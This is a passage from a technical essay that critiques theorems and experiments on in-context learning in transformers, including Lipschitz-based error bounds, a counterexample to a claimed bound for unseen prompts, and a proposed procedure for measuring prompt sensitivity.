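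The limits are far apart. With d = 5, n = 200, σ = 0.01 and L = 1, Λ is 2 million. If we ignore the unknown factors, w lies between about 8 and 63. For L = 10, it lies between about 15 and 235. The ranges overlap until the two Lipschitz constants differ by a factor of √Λ, or about 1,400. The theorem therefore supports the general trend, but it doesn't establish that a tenfold steeper family leads to a narrower window in this setting.

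### Which new tasks the trained unit can handle

Suppose training has set the window on ReLU tasks with constant L. Collins and colleagues then bound the expected squared error on any new L-Lipschitz task, ReLU or not, by a multiple of

L² / Λ^(1/(d+2)).

This guarantee holds for a function that the unit was not trained on, even if the function comes from a family that was absent from training. It requires only that the function stay within the limit on steepness, and that the distribution of inputs, the number of demonstrations and the level of noise be the same as in training.

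The bound falls only as n^(−1/(d+2)) with the number of demonstrations n. At d = 5 that is n^(−1/7), so reducing the bound tenfold takes 10^7 times as many demonstrations. The best possible rate for Lipschitz functions, which Stone derived, has twice this exponent, so the same reduction takes about 3,200 times as many. The rough calculation above also gives Stone's exponent, so the slower rate may come from the proof rather than from attention.

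The same theorem has lower bounds for ReLU tasks with a different constant L′. If L′ is larger than L, the expected squared error is at least a multiple of

L′² / Λ^(2/(d+2)).

If L′ is smaller, the error is at least a multiple of

σ² × Λ^(d/(2(d+2))) / n.

The second bound can't hold without σ², which the paper's statement leaves out. If every new function is constant, the unit's only error is a weighted average of the noise, and the expected square of that error is at most σ². With the numbers above, the bound without σ² is about 0.9, ignoring the unknown factor, while σ² is 0.0001.

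Collins and colleagues conclude that the unit can learn a new task from its prompt if and only if the task's Lipschitz constant is similar to the training tasks' constant, L. The "only if" is too strong. Any function with a smaller constant is also L-Lipschitz, so the upper bound still applies, although a unit trained on steeper tasks averages out less noise than it could.

The guarantee doesn't hold for steeper tasks, but those tasks are harder for any unit, and the theorem doesn't show that training on them would have helped much. Again ignoring unknown factors, with L = 1 and L′ = 10 the lower bound for the mismatched unit is about 1.6 and the upper bound for a unit trained on the steeper tasks is about 6.5, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the two units do equally well.

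Softmax matters for these results. Linear attention, a simplified version common in theoretical work, uses the scores directly as weights. Changing the scale of M multiplies every weight by the same amount, so there is no window to adjust. Collins and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of linear attention on ReLU tasks is at least a multiple of L², however many demonstrations it gets. One reason is that, for fixed demonstrations, its prediction for −x is always minus its prediction for x, so it can't represent an offset b, which has the same sign at both points. Since b is random between −L and L, this alone makes the expected squared error at least L²/3.

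### The experiments

Collins and colleagues first tested the window theorem by training attention units with d = 5, usually with L = 1, σ = 0.01 and n = 20, and varying one of these quantities at a time. They used ReLU tasks and cosine tasks, where the answer is the cosine of L times the input's coordinate in a random direction. They measured the size of M, which is larger for narrower windows, and ran each condition ten times. M increased with L for both families, whether the inputs were spread evenly over the sphere or weighted towards some directions. During training, M grew faster with more demonstrations and more slowly with more noise. The trend with L appears at much smaller differences in L than the theorem can resolve.

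Another set of experiments, with n = 200 and σ = 0.01, tested transfer to new tasks. The researchers trained units on affine, ReLU and cosine tasks, all with Lipschitz constant 1, and tested each unit on all three families. The test error depended little on the training family, which is good evidence that what the units learned wasn't specific to one kind of function.

They then compared three units on cosine tasks with constant 1. The first had trained on affine tasks with constant 1, the second on cosine tasks with constant 0.1, and the third on cosine tasks with constant 10. Only the first did well, although the other two had trained on the same family of tasks as the test. The paper's caption wrongly lists the first unit's training tasks as cosine tasks with constant 1, but the text and the plot's legend both give affine tasks. If the caption were right, the successful unit would have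 trained on exactly the tasks in the test.

The theory predicts the failure of the unit trained with constant 0.1. Its training answers all lay between 0.995 and 1, a smaller spread than the noise, so narrowing its window would have reduced its training error very little. Noise can't be the main reason the unit trained with constant 10 fails, although the theory attributes that failure to a window too narrow to average out the noise. The noise adds at most 0.0001 to the expected squared error, whereas a unit that ignored the query and averaged all 200 answers would have an error of about 0.01.

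Sparse demonstrations are a more likely cause. On this sphere, the nearest of 200 random demonstrations is typically about 0.4 from the query. A cosine with Lipschitz constant 10 can go through more than half a cycle over that distance, so the nearest answers are a poor guide to the correct one, and training may not find a useful window. If so, the experiment shows that training on very steep tasks can leave a unit unprepared for gentle ones, but for a reason the theorem does not cover.

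### Learning which differences to ignore

The unit can also learn from the training tasks which parts of an input matter. Collins and colleagues study linear tasks in which inputs vary in d directions but the answer depends on only k of them, and these k directions are the same in every task. The variation in the other directions can be arbitrarily large.

They prove that the best M then ignores the irrelevant directions, so the unit measures distance only in the k directions that matter. The proof covers answers without noise, or noisy prompts with two demonstrations, and it limits the size of M in the relevant directions. The experiments used d = 10, k = 2, 50 demonstrations and slight noise. Softmax attention found the relevant directions for affine, quadratic and cosine tasks, and its test error fell as it did so, while linear attention found no useful structure.

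If the bound for new tasks applied with 2 in place of 10, a tenfold reduction would take 10^4 times as many demonstrations instead of 10^12 times as many. The theorem for linear tasks doesn't prove that the bound applies with 2, but it shows how training can supply a better distance than one that counts all coordinates equally.

This learned distance only suits new tasks that depend on the same directions as the training tasks. Suppose one direction records whether a prompt contains "not", and no training task depended on it. The best unit for the training tasks then gives the same answer to two refund prompts that differ only in that word, even if a new task needs opposite answers. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because the unit also ignores the word when it compares them with the query.

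### Later theory of in-context regression

Averaging nearby answers makes little use of regularities that the training tasks share. Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, put a deep neural network before a linear attention layer so that the model can learn these regularities. The network turns each input into N features, and the attention layer uses the demonstrations to determine how to combine them for the current task. The earlier objection to linear attention doesn't apply, because the features can be nonlinear functions of the input.

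Their main result concerns tasks with smoothness α, where a larger α means a smoother function. With enough training tasks, the expected squared error shrinks nearly as fast as

n^(−2α/(2α+d)),

which is close to the best possible. For α = 1, roughly the Lipschitz case, the exponent is the same as Stone's. For α = 5 and d = 5 it is −2/3, so a tenfold reduction takes about 32 times as many demonstrations.

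The exponent comes from a trade-off in the number of features. Using only N features leaves an error of about N^(−2α/d), and estimating N coefficients from n noisy demonstrations adds about N/n. These are equal when N = n^(d/(2α+d)), which gives the rate above. The proof separately bounds the error from having only T training tasks. That bound includes a term of about N²/T, which dominates unless T is at least about nN. For 1,000 demonstrations with α = 1 and d = 5, N is about 139, so the model needs at least about 139,000 training tasks.

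Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki also show that a model can beat the best rate based on smoothness alone if the training tasks share suitable features that the network can learn. They also prove that, in such a setting, no method can reach the best rate with too few training tasks. The first result fits the earlier point about sums, where knowing that the answer is a weighted sum of the terms helps far more than knowing that it changes slowly.

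T counts independent tasks from the same distribution as the new task. The paper suggests that language models train on so much data that T is practically infinite, but a large quantity of text need not contain many tasks like the user's. The new inputs must also come from the training distribution. The theorem describes the model that fits the training data best, and the paper leaves open whether training finds that model.

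*Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) shows that a transformer can reach the best possible rate with fewer parameters and training prompts than earlier results needed. It constructs a transformer that approximates a local polynomial estimator, which fits a line or curve to the nearby demonstrations instead of averaging their answers. For "add 3", a line through the three demonstrations gives exactly 6 for a query of 3, and 23 for a query of 20. The transformer finds the fit by gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections, as it processes the prompt. The guarantee on the rate, too, is for the transformer with the lowest error on its training prompts.

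In *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Li, Duan and Liang (2025) study whether training reaches a good solution. They analyse gradient descent on one softmax attention layer, starting from M = 0, and prove that the prediction error gets close to zero in a reasonable number of steps. Attention to the relevant demonstrations first rises quickly and then approaches 1, while attention to the others fades more slowly and can oscillate.

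In this analysis, L affects how fast the model trains. When L is above a certain threshold, the corrections at each step are larger, and training has to take smaller steps than it safely could below the threshold. However, a large enough L can still speed up training by making different inputs easier to tell apart.

Li and colleagues' setting removes most of the difficulty that the Lipschitz argument is about. Every input is one of K well-separated vectors, the answers have no noise, and the number of demonstrations must be at least of order K³. For K = 100 that means about a million, so each vector appears in the prompt many times. Although the function is new, the trained layer answers a query by finding demonstrations with the same input, at distance zero, and copying their answer. Li and colleagues report similar training behaviour in experiments with continuous inputs, but their proof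 doesn't establish how well the layer predicts answers for inputs that fall between demonstrations.

### From one attention unit to a language model

These theorems cover functions that weren't in the training data, but they assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. Collins and colleagues' guarantee also requires the new function to be no steeper than the limit set for the training tasks. If the demonstrations are sums of two-digit numbers and the query has nine-digit numbers, the attention unit can still only return an average of the small answers, however well it was trained on two-digit sums.

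Collins and colleagues analyse a single attention unit, but a language model has many, spread over many layers. They note that multiple layers are hard to study because each layer changes the inputs to the next. They add that no one has yet explained mathematically why training on next-token prediction produces in-context learning. Their unit applies the same w to every prompt, whereas a deeper model might estimate from the demonstrations how steep the current task is and adjust. A language model may therefore be more capable and less predictable than the theorem suggests.

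Averaging alone can't explain how a model gets simple sums right. In the prompt with "15 + 85 = 100" and "65 + 12 = 77", any average of those answers lies between 77 and 100, but the correct answer to "43 + 90 =" is 133. A model that answers 133 must be using something it learned about addition before it saw the prompt. Some of its attention units may still average over neighbours, but the window theorem doesn't explain the correct answer.

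Even if a model did work this way, a user would need to know that the new task's Lipschitz constant is no larger than that of the training tasks. For text from the internet, that constant is unknown. Pairs of demonstrations with exact answers give only a lower bound on the new task's constant, so they can show that it is too large for the guarantee to apply, but not that it is small enough.

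## Bounding the error on one unseen prompt

The theorems about in-context regression bound the average error over prompts from the training source, but a user with one unfamiliar prompt wants a bound on the error for that prompt. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong et al., March 2026) claims to give one for any prompt absent from pretraining, and for whole transformers instead of a single attention unit. The version in the main text is false, and although the appendix has one that is correct under its assumptions, actual prompts don't satisfy them, and the bound is always weaker than the one from the elementary inequality.

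### The claimed bound

The loss on a prompt is the distance between the model's output and that of a target model, an ideal transformer for the task. Let S be the largest loss on any pretraining prompt. The theorem in the main text is then

loss on the new prompt ≤ C × κ^(L²) × S

where C is an unspecified constant. L reflects how fast the loss changes along a straight line from the new prompt to a pretraining prompt, for whichever pretraining prompt makes it smallest. κ is a number above 1 that grows as the new prompt moves away from the pretraining data.

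This would be a remarkable result, because the new formula only multiplies S. If S is zero, the loss is also zero on every new prompt the theorem covers, however distant. The elementary inequality adds a distance term to the known error, so it allows a model with no known errors to be wrong on a nearby prompt.

### The four steps of the proof

The first step reduces the problem to one dimension. Draw a straight line from the pretraining prompt to the new one, and let t run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The loss along the line is a function of t, with a Lipschitz constant of at most

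l = (Lipschitz constant of the loss near the line) × (length of the line).

The second step replaces this function with a polynomial. Suppose a coin that lands heads with probability t is tossed n times, and the loss is read at the position equal to the share of heads. The expected value of that loss is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, known as the Bernstein polynomial. The share of heads has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), so the polynomial differs from the loss by at most l/(2√n), which is 0.05 for l = 1 and n = 100.

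The third step uses the Remez inequality, a result about polynomials from 1936. Suppose pretraining prompts fill a share m of the line, and let A = 4/m. Then a polynomial of degree n is at most A^n times as large anywhere on the line as its largest value on that share. For instance, t³ is at most 1/8 on the first half of the line and reaches 1 at the end, so it grows by a factor of 8, while the inequality allows a factor of 8³ = 512. The growth is limited because a polynomial of degree n has at most n zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so it can't stay at zero along a stretch of the line and then rise.

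The last step returns from the polynomial to the loss. On the covered share, the polynomial can exceed the loss by l/(2√n), and the Remez inequality multiplies this excess by A^n along with the loss itself. At the new prompt, the loss can exceed the polynomial by another l/(2√n). Together these give the formal theorem in the appendix:

loss on the new prompt ≤ A^n × S + (1 + A^n) × l/(2√n).

This holds for every whole number n from 1 upwards. Tong and colleagues choose n to be l² rounded up, which makes l/√n at most 1, and obtain

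loss on the new prompt ≤ A^n × S + (1 + A^n)/2.

The informal theorem leaves out the second term. The proof sketch in the main text keeps a term proportional to l/√n but drops the A^n that multiplies it. Dropping this factor makes the term appear to shrink toward zero as n increases, when it actually grows.

### Weaker than the elementary inequality

Suppose S is zero, l is 1 and pretraining prompts fill half the line, so that A is 8. The formal theorem with n = 1 then bounds the loss by (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5. The elementary inequality, applied from one end of the line to the other, gives a bound of 0 + 1 = 1. Applied from the covered point nearest to the new prompt, which is at most half the line away, it gives a bound of 0.5.

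The elementary bound, S + l, is smaller than the formal bound for every n and every pretraining prompt. The covered share can't exceed the whole line, so A is at least 4. The formal bound is therefore at least 4S + 2.5l when n = 1, and it increases with n. In the example it is 4.5 for n = 1, about 23 for n = 2 and over 1,000 for n = 4. The elementary bound is at most 40% of the smallest bound the formal theorem can give, and it needs only the smoothness assumption, one of the theorem's two.

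The simplified formula, with n equal to l² rounded up, is worse because its second term is at least 2.5 for any S and l. If losses run from 0 to 1, the bound is vacuous for every new prompt, even one extremely close to a pretraining prompt on which the model is perfect.

Another problem with using S is that it is the loss on the single worst pretraining prompt, although Tong and colleagues describe it as the model's intrinsic ability at in-context learning. A model trained on a large part of the internet will inevitably do badly on some of it. The formal theorem multiplies that worst loss by at least 4, so one pretraining prompt with a loss of 0.25 makes the bound vacuous for all new prompts. The elementary inequality, by contrast, requires only one nearby prompt with a low loss.

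### A counterexample to the informal theorem

Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and pretraining covers every input from 0 to 0.5. The model always outputs 0. The correct answer is 0 for inputs up to 0.5, then rises with a slope of 1, so it equals x − 0.5 for any larger input x. The model's loss is 0 throughout the pretraining range but 0.5 at x = 1.

Since S is zero, the informal theorem gives a loss of zero at x = 1 for any C, κ and L. The formal theorem allows a loss of up to 4.5, which is true but unhelpful. The elementary inequality, starting from the known input 0.5, gives exactly 0.5.

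The contradiction remains when the training loss is small but not zero. If the model outputs −0.001 everywhere, S is 0.001 and the loss at x = 1 is 0.501, so C × κ^(L²) must be at least 501. If it outputs −0.000001, that product must be at least 500,001. The smoothness of the loss and the coverage of the line are the same in both cases, so no fixed value of C works. The formula could hold if C depended on S, but C would have to grow as S shrinks, and a low training loss would then no longer lower the bound.

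The argument fails in this example because the Remez inequality greatly magnifies small errors. For n = 1, 2 and 4, the polynomials are t/2, t²/2 and t³ − t⁴/2. On the first half of the line, where the loss is zero, they reach 0.25, 0.125 and about 0.094. The inequality multiplies these errors by 8, 64 and 4,096, which gives upper bounds of 2, 8 and 384 on a loss of 0.5.

A Lipschitz function can stay flat for half the line and then start to rise, which a polynomial can't do. If we knew that the difference between model and target was a polynomial of degree n along the line, the Remez inequality alone would give a bound of A^n × S, with no second term. That bound would be a guarantee, though a weak one unless n was small. A Lipschitz assumption doesn't imply that the difference is a polynomial, and the paper gives no other reason to expect it.

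### Lines through points that match no text

The line in the proof runs through embedding space, and most points on it correspond to no text. For example, the midpoint between "43 + 90 =" and "44 + 90 =" includes a vector that is not the embedding of any token.

Language models can process vectors that lie between the embeddings of two words, and there is evidence that they do so in an orderly way. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports experiments with such vectors. When the researchers asked a model to repeat the "word" between apples and bananas, only tokens related to the two fruits stood out. Models treated a point between cats and dogs as an animal, but whether they said it meows depended on its position between the two. Points between Boolean operators, which combine true and false statements, behaved like fuzzy operators with truth values between true and false,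 although the models often got the ordinary operators wrong.

These results make it more believable that the model's output changes gradually along a line. But the theorem is about the loss, which also requires a correct answer at every point on the line. Some points may have none. For example, there is no correct answer to whether something halfway between a cat and a dog meows. Tong and colleagues define the target as a transformer, so it has an output at every point. However, many transformers could give the same outputs on all texts but different outputs at points between texts, and the Lipschitz constant of the loss along the line depends on which of these transformers we call the target. The elementary inequality avoids this problem because it can compare two actual prompts without a line between them.

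The paper's choice of output causes another difficulty. In the main theorem's setting, the model always outputs its most probable token, so the loss can only stay the same or jump. If the loss is Lipschitz along the line, as the theorem assumes, the new prompt has exactly the same loss as the pretraining prompt, and no theorem about polynomials is needed. The assumption fails whenever the loss differs at the two ends. Tong and colleagues avoid this later in the paper by using probabilities as the output.

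The second assumption is that pretraining prompts fill a positive length of the line. This is false for actual prompts, because a line can pass through only finitely many of them and isolated points have no length. So m is zero and A is infinite. The proof sketch allows the covered set to be any larger set with positive length, but this doesn't fix the problem, because S limits the loss only at pretraining prompts and not at the added points.

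One could try to repair the assumption by counting points close to a pretraining prompt as covered. Suppose l is 1, the model has zero loss on the pretraining prompt at the start of the line, and we count the first tenth of the line as covered. The elementary inequality then bounds the loss there by 0.1. With m = 0.1, A is 40, and the formal theorem gives a bound of 40 × 0.1 + 41/2 = 24.5, whereas applying the elementary inequality directly to the new prompt gives a bound of 1.

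The line also requires padding the shorter prompt with zero vectors. Tong and colleagues prove that this changes the output of an attention step by at most 2V times the share of attention that goes to the padding, where V is the length of the longest vector being averaged. Suppose V is 1 and some real token has a score 5 higher than any padding token. The change then stays below 0.1 with up to 7 padding tokens, or up to 1,159 if the score is 10 higher. This bound covers one attention step with the other inputs unchanged, and later layers may magnify the change.

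### What makes a demonstration informative

The theorem fails, but the ideas behind it still have value. Tong and colleagues want to explain why some demonstrations work better than others, and their main example is good. A prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks for the city that goes with the USA. Tokyo and Paris are each the capital and the largest city of their country, so the answer could be Washington or New York. If the demonstrations are Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, only the largest-city rule fits.

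In the first prompt, a small change can determine the answer. Replacing France and Paris with Turkey and Istanbul makes the answer New York, while replacing them with Turkey and Ankara makes it Washington. In the second prompt, replacing one demonstration with another largest-city example does not change the answer. Tong and colleagues describe the first prompt as having a large Lipschitz constant and the second as having a small one.

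This fairly describes how the *answer* changes, but the Lipschitz constant in their theorem is for the *loss*. If a model switches to New York or Washington exactly when it should, its loss stays at zero, however sharply its answers change. If it answers "New York" every time, its output has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but its loss jumps whenever the correct answer becomes Washington. The example therefore supports a more modest point that doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, which is that a prompt should contain enough evidence to rule out the tasks the user doesn't want.

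### Errors along a chain of thought

The second theorem concerns prompts whose demonstrations include intermediate steps. Its informal version bounds the loss by a sum over the steps, where each term is the worst pretraining loss on that step times a factor that grows exponentially with the square of the step's Lipschitz parameter. The authors conclude that writing out steps helps when each step is familiar to the model and the demonstrations make clear what the step involves.

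Each term in this sum comes from the informal version of the first theorem, so the counterexample applies here too. The formal version has an extra term equal to the difference between the model's final answer, reached through its own steps, and the correct final answer, reached through correct steps. Users care most about this error, but it is on the right-hand side of the inequality with no limit on its size. The theorem bounds only the loss on the last step, given whatever steps the model has already written.

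The ingredients of the proof do give a useful result if one rearranges them. By the triangle inequality,

error in the final answer ≤ loss on the last step + (target's constant) × (gap between the model's chain and the correct chain).

Tong and colleagues assume that each step multiplies the existing gap by at most α and adds at most β times its own loss to this gap. For a chain of five steps with a loss of 0.01 each, a constant of 1 for the target and β = 1, the final error is at most 0.05 if α is 1. If α is 2, the losses of the first four steps are multiplied by 8, 4, 2 and 1, the fifth step's loss is added once, and the final error is at most 0.16.

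This bound supports the paper's conclusion about familiar steps, as long as the steps don't magnify earlier mistakes too much. Like the bound of Liang and colleagues, it adds up the losses on the steps, and we need a separate reason to believe that those losses are small on a new chain.

### When instructions stop mattering

The soundest theorem in the paper is about instructions, and it barely uses smoothness. Tong and colleagues suppose that there is a finite set of possible tasks, and that an ideally trained model weighs each task by how probable it makes the whole prompt. For any wrong task, the odds against the right one are then

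(odds from the instruction, the query and prior frequency) × (odds from the demonstrations).

The first factor stays below a fixed limit. The second shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, because the demonstrations are independent and, on average, more probable under the right task. Suppose a misleading instruction favours a wrong task by 1,000 to 1, and each demonstration is four times as probable under the right task. After five demonstrations the odds are about even, and after ten they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the right task. Enough demonstrations can outweigh an instruction to subtract when every example shows a sum. The result covers prompts with no instruction, prompts with one instruction, right or wrong, given once or repeated, and prompts with several different correct instructions.

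Tong and colleagues use smoothness only to keep the first factor finite. They assume that the logarithm of an instruction's probability changes at a limited rate, so no instruction in a bounded region can be infinitely strong evidence against the right task.

A novel prompt must still meet demanding conditions. As in Tong and colleagues' other paper, the right task must have had a positive probability in training. The demonstrations must also come from the source that the model associates with that task. For a real model, Tong and colleagues add a term for the average gap between its predictions and the ideal ones. They average over prompts like those in training, so the gap could be much larger for prompts from a new source.

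They also argue that low sensitivity to instructions means a small Lipschitz constant and hence, by their first theorem, strong generalisation. This doesn't follow, even apart from the problems with that theorem. If the demonstrations are Tokyo and Paris, which are both capitals and largest cities, and the instruction is "Give the capital", only the instruction decides between Washington and New York. A model that ignored it would be insensitive to instructions and might well be wrong.

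The last theorem gives an upper bound on the error when every demonstration in the prompt carries a different wrong instruction, such as "1 − 2 → 3" followed by "product(4, 5) → 9". The bound contains a term that doesn't shrink as demonstrations accumulate, but the error itself could still go to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the "failure of convergence" in its title, which would mean that the model's predictions don't approach the correct ones.

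Under the paper's own assumptions, the error goes to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. The proof considers sequences of N instructions within a fixed distance R of a reference sequence. By the calculation the paper uses for a smaller region, the instructions can raise the odds of a wrong task by a factor of at most about exp(2GR√N), where G limits how fast the log-probabilities change. The demonstrations lower those odds by a factor of exp(αN), where α is now the rate at which evidence accumulates. Since N grows faster than √N, the odds of the wrong task go to zero. If 2GR is 5 and α is 1, the two factors cancel at 25 demonstrations, and at 100 the odds are at most about e^(−50). The paper's bound doesn't shrink because the proof uses polynomials again. With one-dimensional instructions, ten demonstrations, polynomials of degree 1 in each instruction and an outer region twice as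 wide as the inner one, the proof's multiplier is already 4^10, over a million.

Conflicting instructions could still do lasting harm in a case that this setting excludes. If each of N instructions is off by the same amount, their joint distance from the reference sequence grows with √N, so the sequence eventually leaves any fixed region. Evidence from the instructions can then accumulate as fast as evidence from the demonstrations. Suppose each demonstration favours the right task by 4 to 1 and each instruction favours one particular wrong task by 5 to 1. Each added pair of one demonstration and one instruction then multiplies the odds of the wrong task against the right one by 1.25, so 20 pairs multiply them by about 87.

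### What the experiments measure

Testing the main theorem directly would require measuring the loss at many points between a new prompt and a pretraining prompt, which none of the paper's experiments does. Most compare accuracy under different conditions, and their results are informative about prompting whether or not the theory is right.

The first experiment used three versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned one on 20,000 separate sums of six-digit numbers and another on the same sums joined into a single long text. They left the third unchanged. They then tested all three on sums of six to ten digits, using 350 new prompts. The version trained on separate sums did best and the unchanged one worst, but the gaps narrowed as the numbers got longer, until all three had similarly low accuracy.

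The authors take the narrowing as a sign that the Lipschitz constant dominates the bound at large distances. A simpler explanation is that accuracy can't fall below zero, so models that all fail must end up close together. The same pattern would follow from any theory in which training on six-digit sums doesn't carry over to ten-digit sums. The middle version may also be a poor measure of intermediate ability. If the paper's default limit of 512 tokens per training text applied here, the model saw only a small fraction of the 20,000 sums.

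The second experiment compared informative ("identifying") demonstrations with ambiguous ones. In one task the model had to name a sport for a given country, and in the other a person for a given company. In the sport task, an identifying demonstration pairs a country with a distinctive national sport, while an ambiguous one pairs it with a sport that several rules could explain. Tong and colleagues drew two, four or eight demonstrations per prompt from a pool of ten for each type, kept the test questions the same, and ran 100 prompts for each of five random seeds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two Qwen models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters.

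| Task and model | Type of demonstration | 2 shown | 4 shown | 8 shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, 30B | Ambiguous | 12.2 | 15.1 | 16.4 |
| Sport, 30B | Identifying | 17.6 | 41.0 | 55.9 |
| Sport, 235B | Ambiguous | 26.5 | 26.7 | 20.2 |
| Sport, 235B | Identifying | 42.1 | 54.2 | 60.2 |
| Person, 30B | Ambiguous | 73.5 | 77.5 | 82.0 |
| Person, 30B | Identifying | 90.8 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| Person, 235B | Ambiguous | 71.3 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
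| Person, 235B | Identifying | 94.0 | 93.1 | 84.5 |

Identifying demonstrations were better in every comparison, often by a wide margin. Tong and colleagues say the advantage generally grows with the number of demonstrations. It does for sports, but for people it stays at about 17 points in the smaller model and shrinks from 23 to 20 in the larger one.

This is good evidence that the choice of demonstrations matters, but it doesn't support a claim about Lipschitz constants in particular, because any account on which a model infers the task from its examples predicts the same result. The low scores on sports may also be partly due to the answer key, which accepts only one sport per country when a country can have several. A model that followed a reasonable rule suggested by the ambiguous examples would still lose marks.

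To test chains of thought, Tong and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 six-digit sums, then asked it to add seven-digit numbers in steps. One method splits off the last digit. To add 1,234,561 and 1,323,212, the model adds 123,456 and 132,321, multiplies by 10, adds 1 and 2, and combines the results. The other method splits off the first digit, so the model adds 1,000,000 and 1,000,000, then 234,561 and 323,212, and combines the results. Splitting off the last digit was much more accurate than asking for the answer directly. Splitting off the first digit was less accurate than asking directly, and its accuracy fell further with more demonstrations in the prompt.

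The two methods differ more in how the model was trained on them than in how hard their steps are. Before the test, the researchers trained the model on the first method, with 500,000 examples according to the main text and 10,000 for each step according to the appendix, and gave it no training on the second. The paper presents this as a comparison between steps that the model has mastered and steps that it hasn't, but 234,561 + 323,212 is a six-digit sum, exactly what the model had practised, and adding two round millions is hardly difficult. The experiment shows that a model does better with a procedure it has practised. To test whether the choice of steps matters by itself, the researchers would have had to train a second model equally on the other procedure.

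In a related test, they mixed passages of Shakespeare into the addition training data, up to half of the total, and accuracy fell only slightly. They conclude that models can ignore irrelevant steps in a chain of thought. But the irrelevant text was in the training data, so the test didn't measure how the model would handle a useless step in the prompt.

The final experiment comes closest to measuring sensitivity. The researchers gave the Qwen models three-digit sums with 1 to 50 demonstrations whose answers were always correct sums. The operator was always a plus sign, always a multiplication sign, or a random mix of wrong operators. With plus signs, the models' confidence was high and stable. With multiplication signs, it started low and recovered as demonstrations were added, perhaps because the models came to treat the sign as a new symbol for addition. With mixed operators, it stayed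 low and erratic.

The main text describes the measured quantity as the gradient of the model's scores with respect to the instruction tokens. According to the appendix, the researchers recorded the log-probability of each correct digit of a fixed answer, 1345, and took "discrete gradients" of these values. These are apparently the changes from one number of demonstrations to the next. If so, they show how much the loss changes when the prompt gains a demonstration, and the largest observed change would be a lower bound on the loss's Lipschitz constant when one added demonstration is the unit of distance. They don't show how the loss changes when only the operator changes, or how steep it is between these prompts and anything in the pretraining data.

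## Testing the argument on real models

None of the theorems so far gives a useful Lipschitz constant for a large language model on actual prompts, so applying the argument requires experiments. Experiments can show that a proposed constant is too small and estimate how often it fails on prompts like those tested. They can't prove an upper bound, just as slopes at sampled inputs can't, because the model's output may change faster on untested inputs.

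### A test procedure

Researchers have to choose the distance measure before they see the results, because they could otherwise choose one that places every failure far from the known prompts. The same applies to the method for comparing outputs and the list of known prompts.

The next step is to draw pairs of prompts at several distances, say 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, including pairs with the same correct answer and pairs with different ones. Measuring the distance of each finished pair is safer than relying on the instruction that produced it. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) does this for altered maths problems. If the language model that writes the variants is asked for a heavy rewrite but returns a mild one, the variant counts as mild.

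Golsefid's distance is 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. It isn't a proper metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. The texts "a" and "ab" are 1/3 apart, and so are "ab" and "b", but "a" and "b" are 1 apart. This doesn't affect the argument here, because the central inequality uses the triangle inequality only for outputs.

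For each pair of prompts, the tester records the change in the model's output, the change in the correct answer and the error on each prompt. Dividing the change in each quantity by the distance between the prompts gives lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the model, the target and the error. The tester has to keep these figures separate because a change in output isn't necessarily a mistake. If "43 + 90" becomes "44 + 90", the output should change.

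Marking answers only as right or wrong makes the ratios hard to interpret. When an answer flips between right and wrong, the change counts as 1 and the ratio is 1 divided by the distance between the inputs, even if the model's probability of answering correctly barely changed. That probability is more informative, and researchers can estimate it from repeated runs if the developer doesn't reveal it.

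If the model samples its answers, the tester also needs repeated runs on identical prompts. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on each of two prompts. If it runs once on each, independently, one answer will be right and the other wrong 9.5% of the time. If the prompts are 0.01 apart, the average ratio of the difference in correctness to the distance is 9.5, even if the change in wording has no effect.

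### Averages and worst cases

In an invented example, a tester measures 1,000 pairs of inputs, each 0.02 apart, with outputs between 0 and 1. In 999 pairs, the ratio of output change to input distance is 0.1, so the output moves by 0.002. In the remaining pair the ratio is 50, so the output moves by 1, from completely right to completely wrong.

| Summary of the invented sample | Ratio |
|---|---|
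| Average | about 0.15 |
| Median | 0.1 |
| 99th percentile | 0.1 |
| Maximum | 50 |

If the average were a Lipschitz constant, the change over this distance would be at most 0.003, but the change in the bad pair is over 300 times as large. Even the 99th percentile does not reflect this change. A tester should therefore report the number of pairs, the average, several upper quantiles and the maximum.

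Sampling can also show how rare steep pairs are. If none of 1,000 independent pairs exceeds some ratio, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of pairs from the same source exceed it. But pairs made from ten rewordings of each of 100 questions are not independent, because a question that is hard in one wording tends to be hard in the others. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, account for this dependence by resampling whole groups of related questions instead of single answers.

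The next step after random sampling is to search deliberately for bad cases, for example by trying many small edits to a prompt and keeping whichever lowers the probability of the correct answer most. Each success raises the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. A failed search is weak evidence that no worse case exists, since the search may have got stuck, as it did for Castin and colleagues.

Finally, the tester should make predictions that can fail. One way is to estimate a Lipschitz constant for the error from half of the questions, use it to bound the errors on the other half, and count the violations. If the estimated constant is 0.5 and one prompt has a known error of 0.02, no prompt at distance 0.2 from it should have an error above 0.12. An error of 0.4 at that distance would mean that the constant is at least 1.9.

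### Small changes to format and wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, compared prompts that differed only in formatting, such as separators, spacing and capital letters. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites a 2024 result by Cao and colleagues for a larger model, Llama-2-70B-chat, in which the best and worst wordings were 45 points apart.

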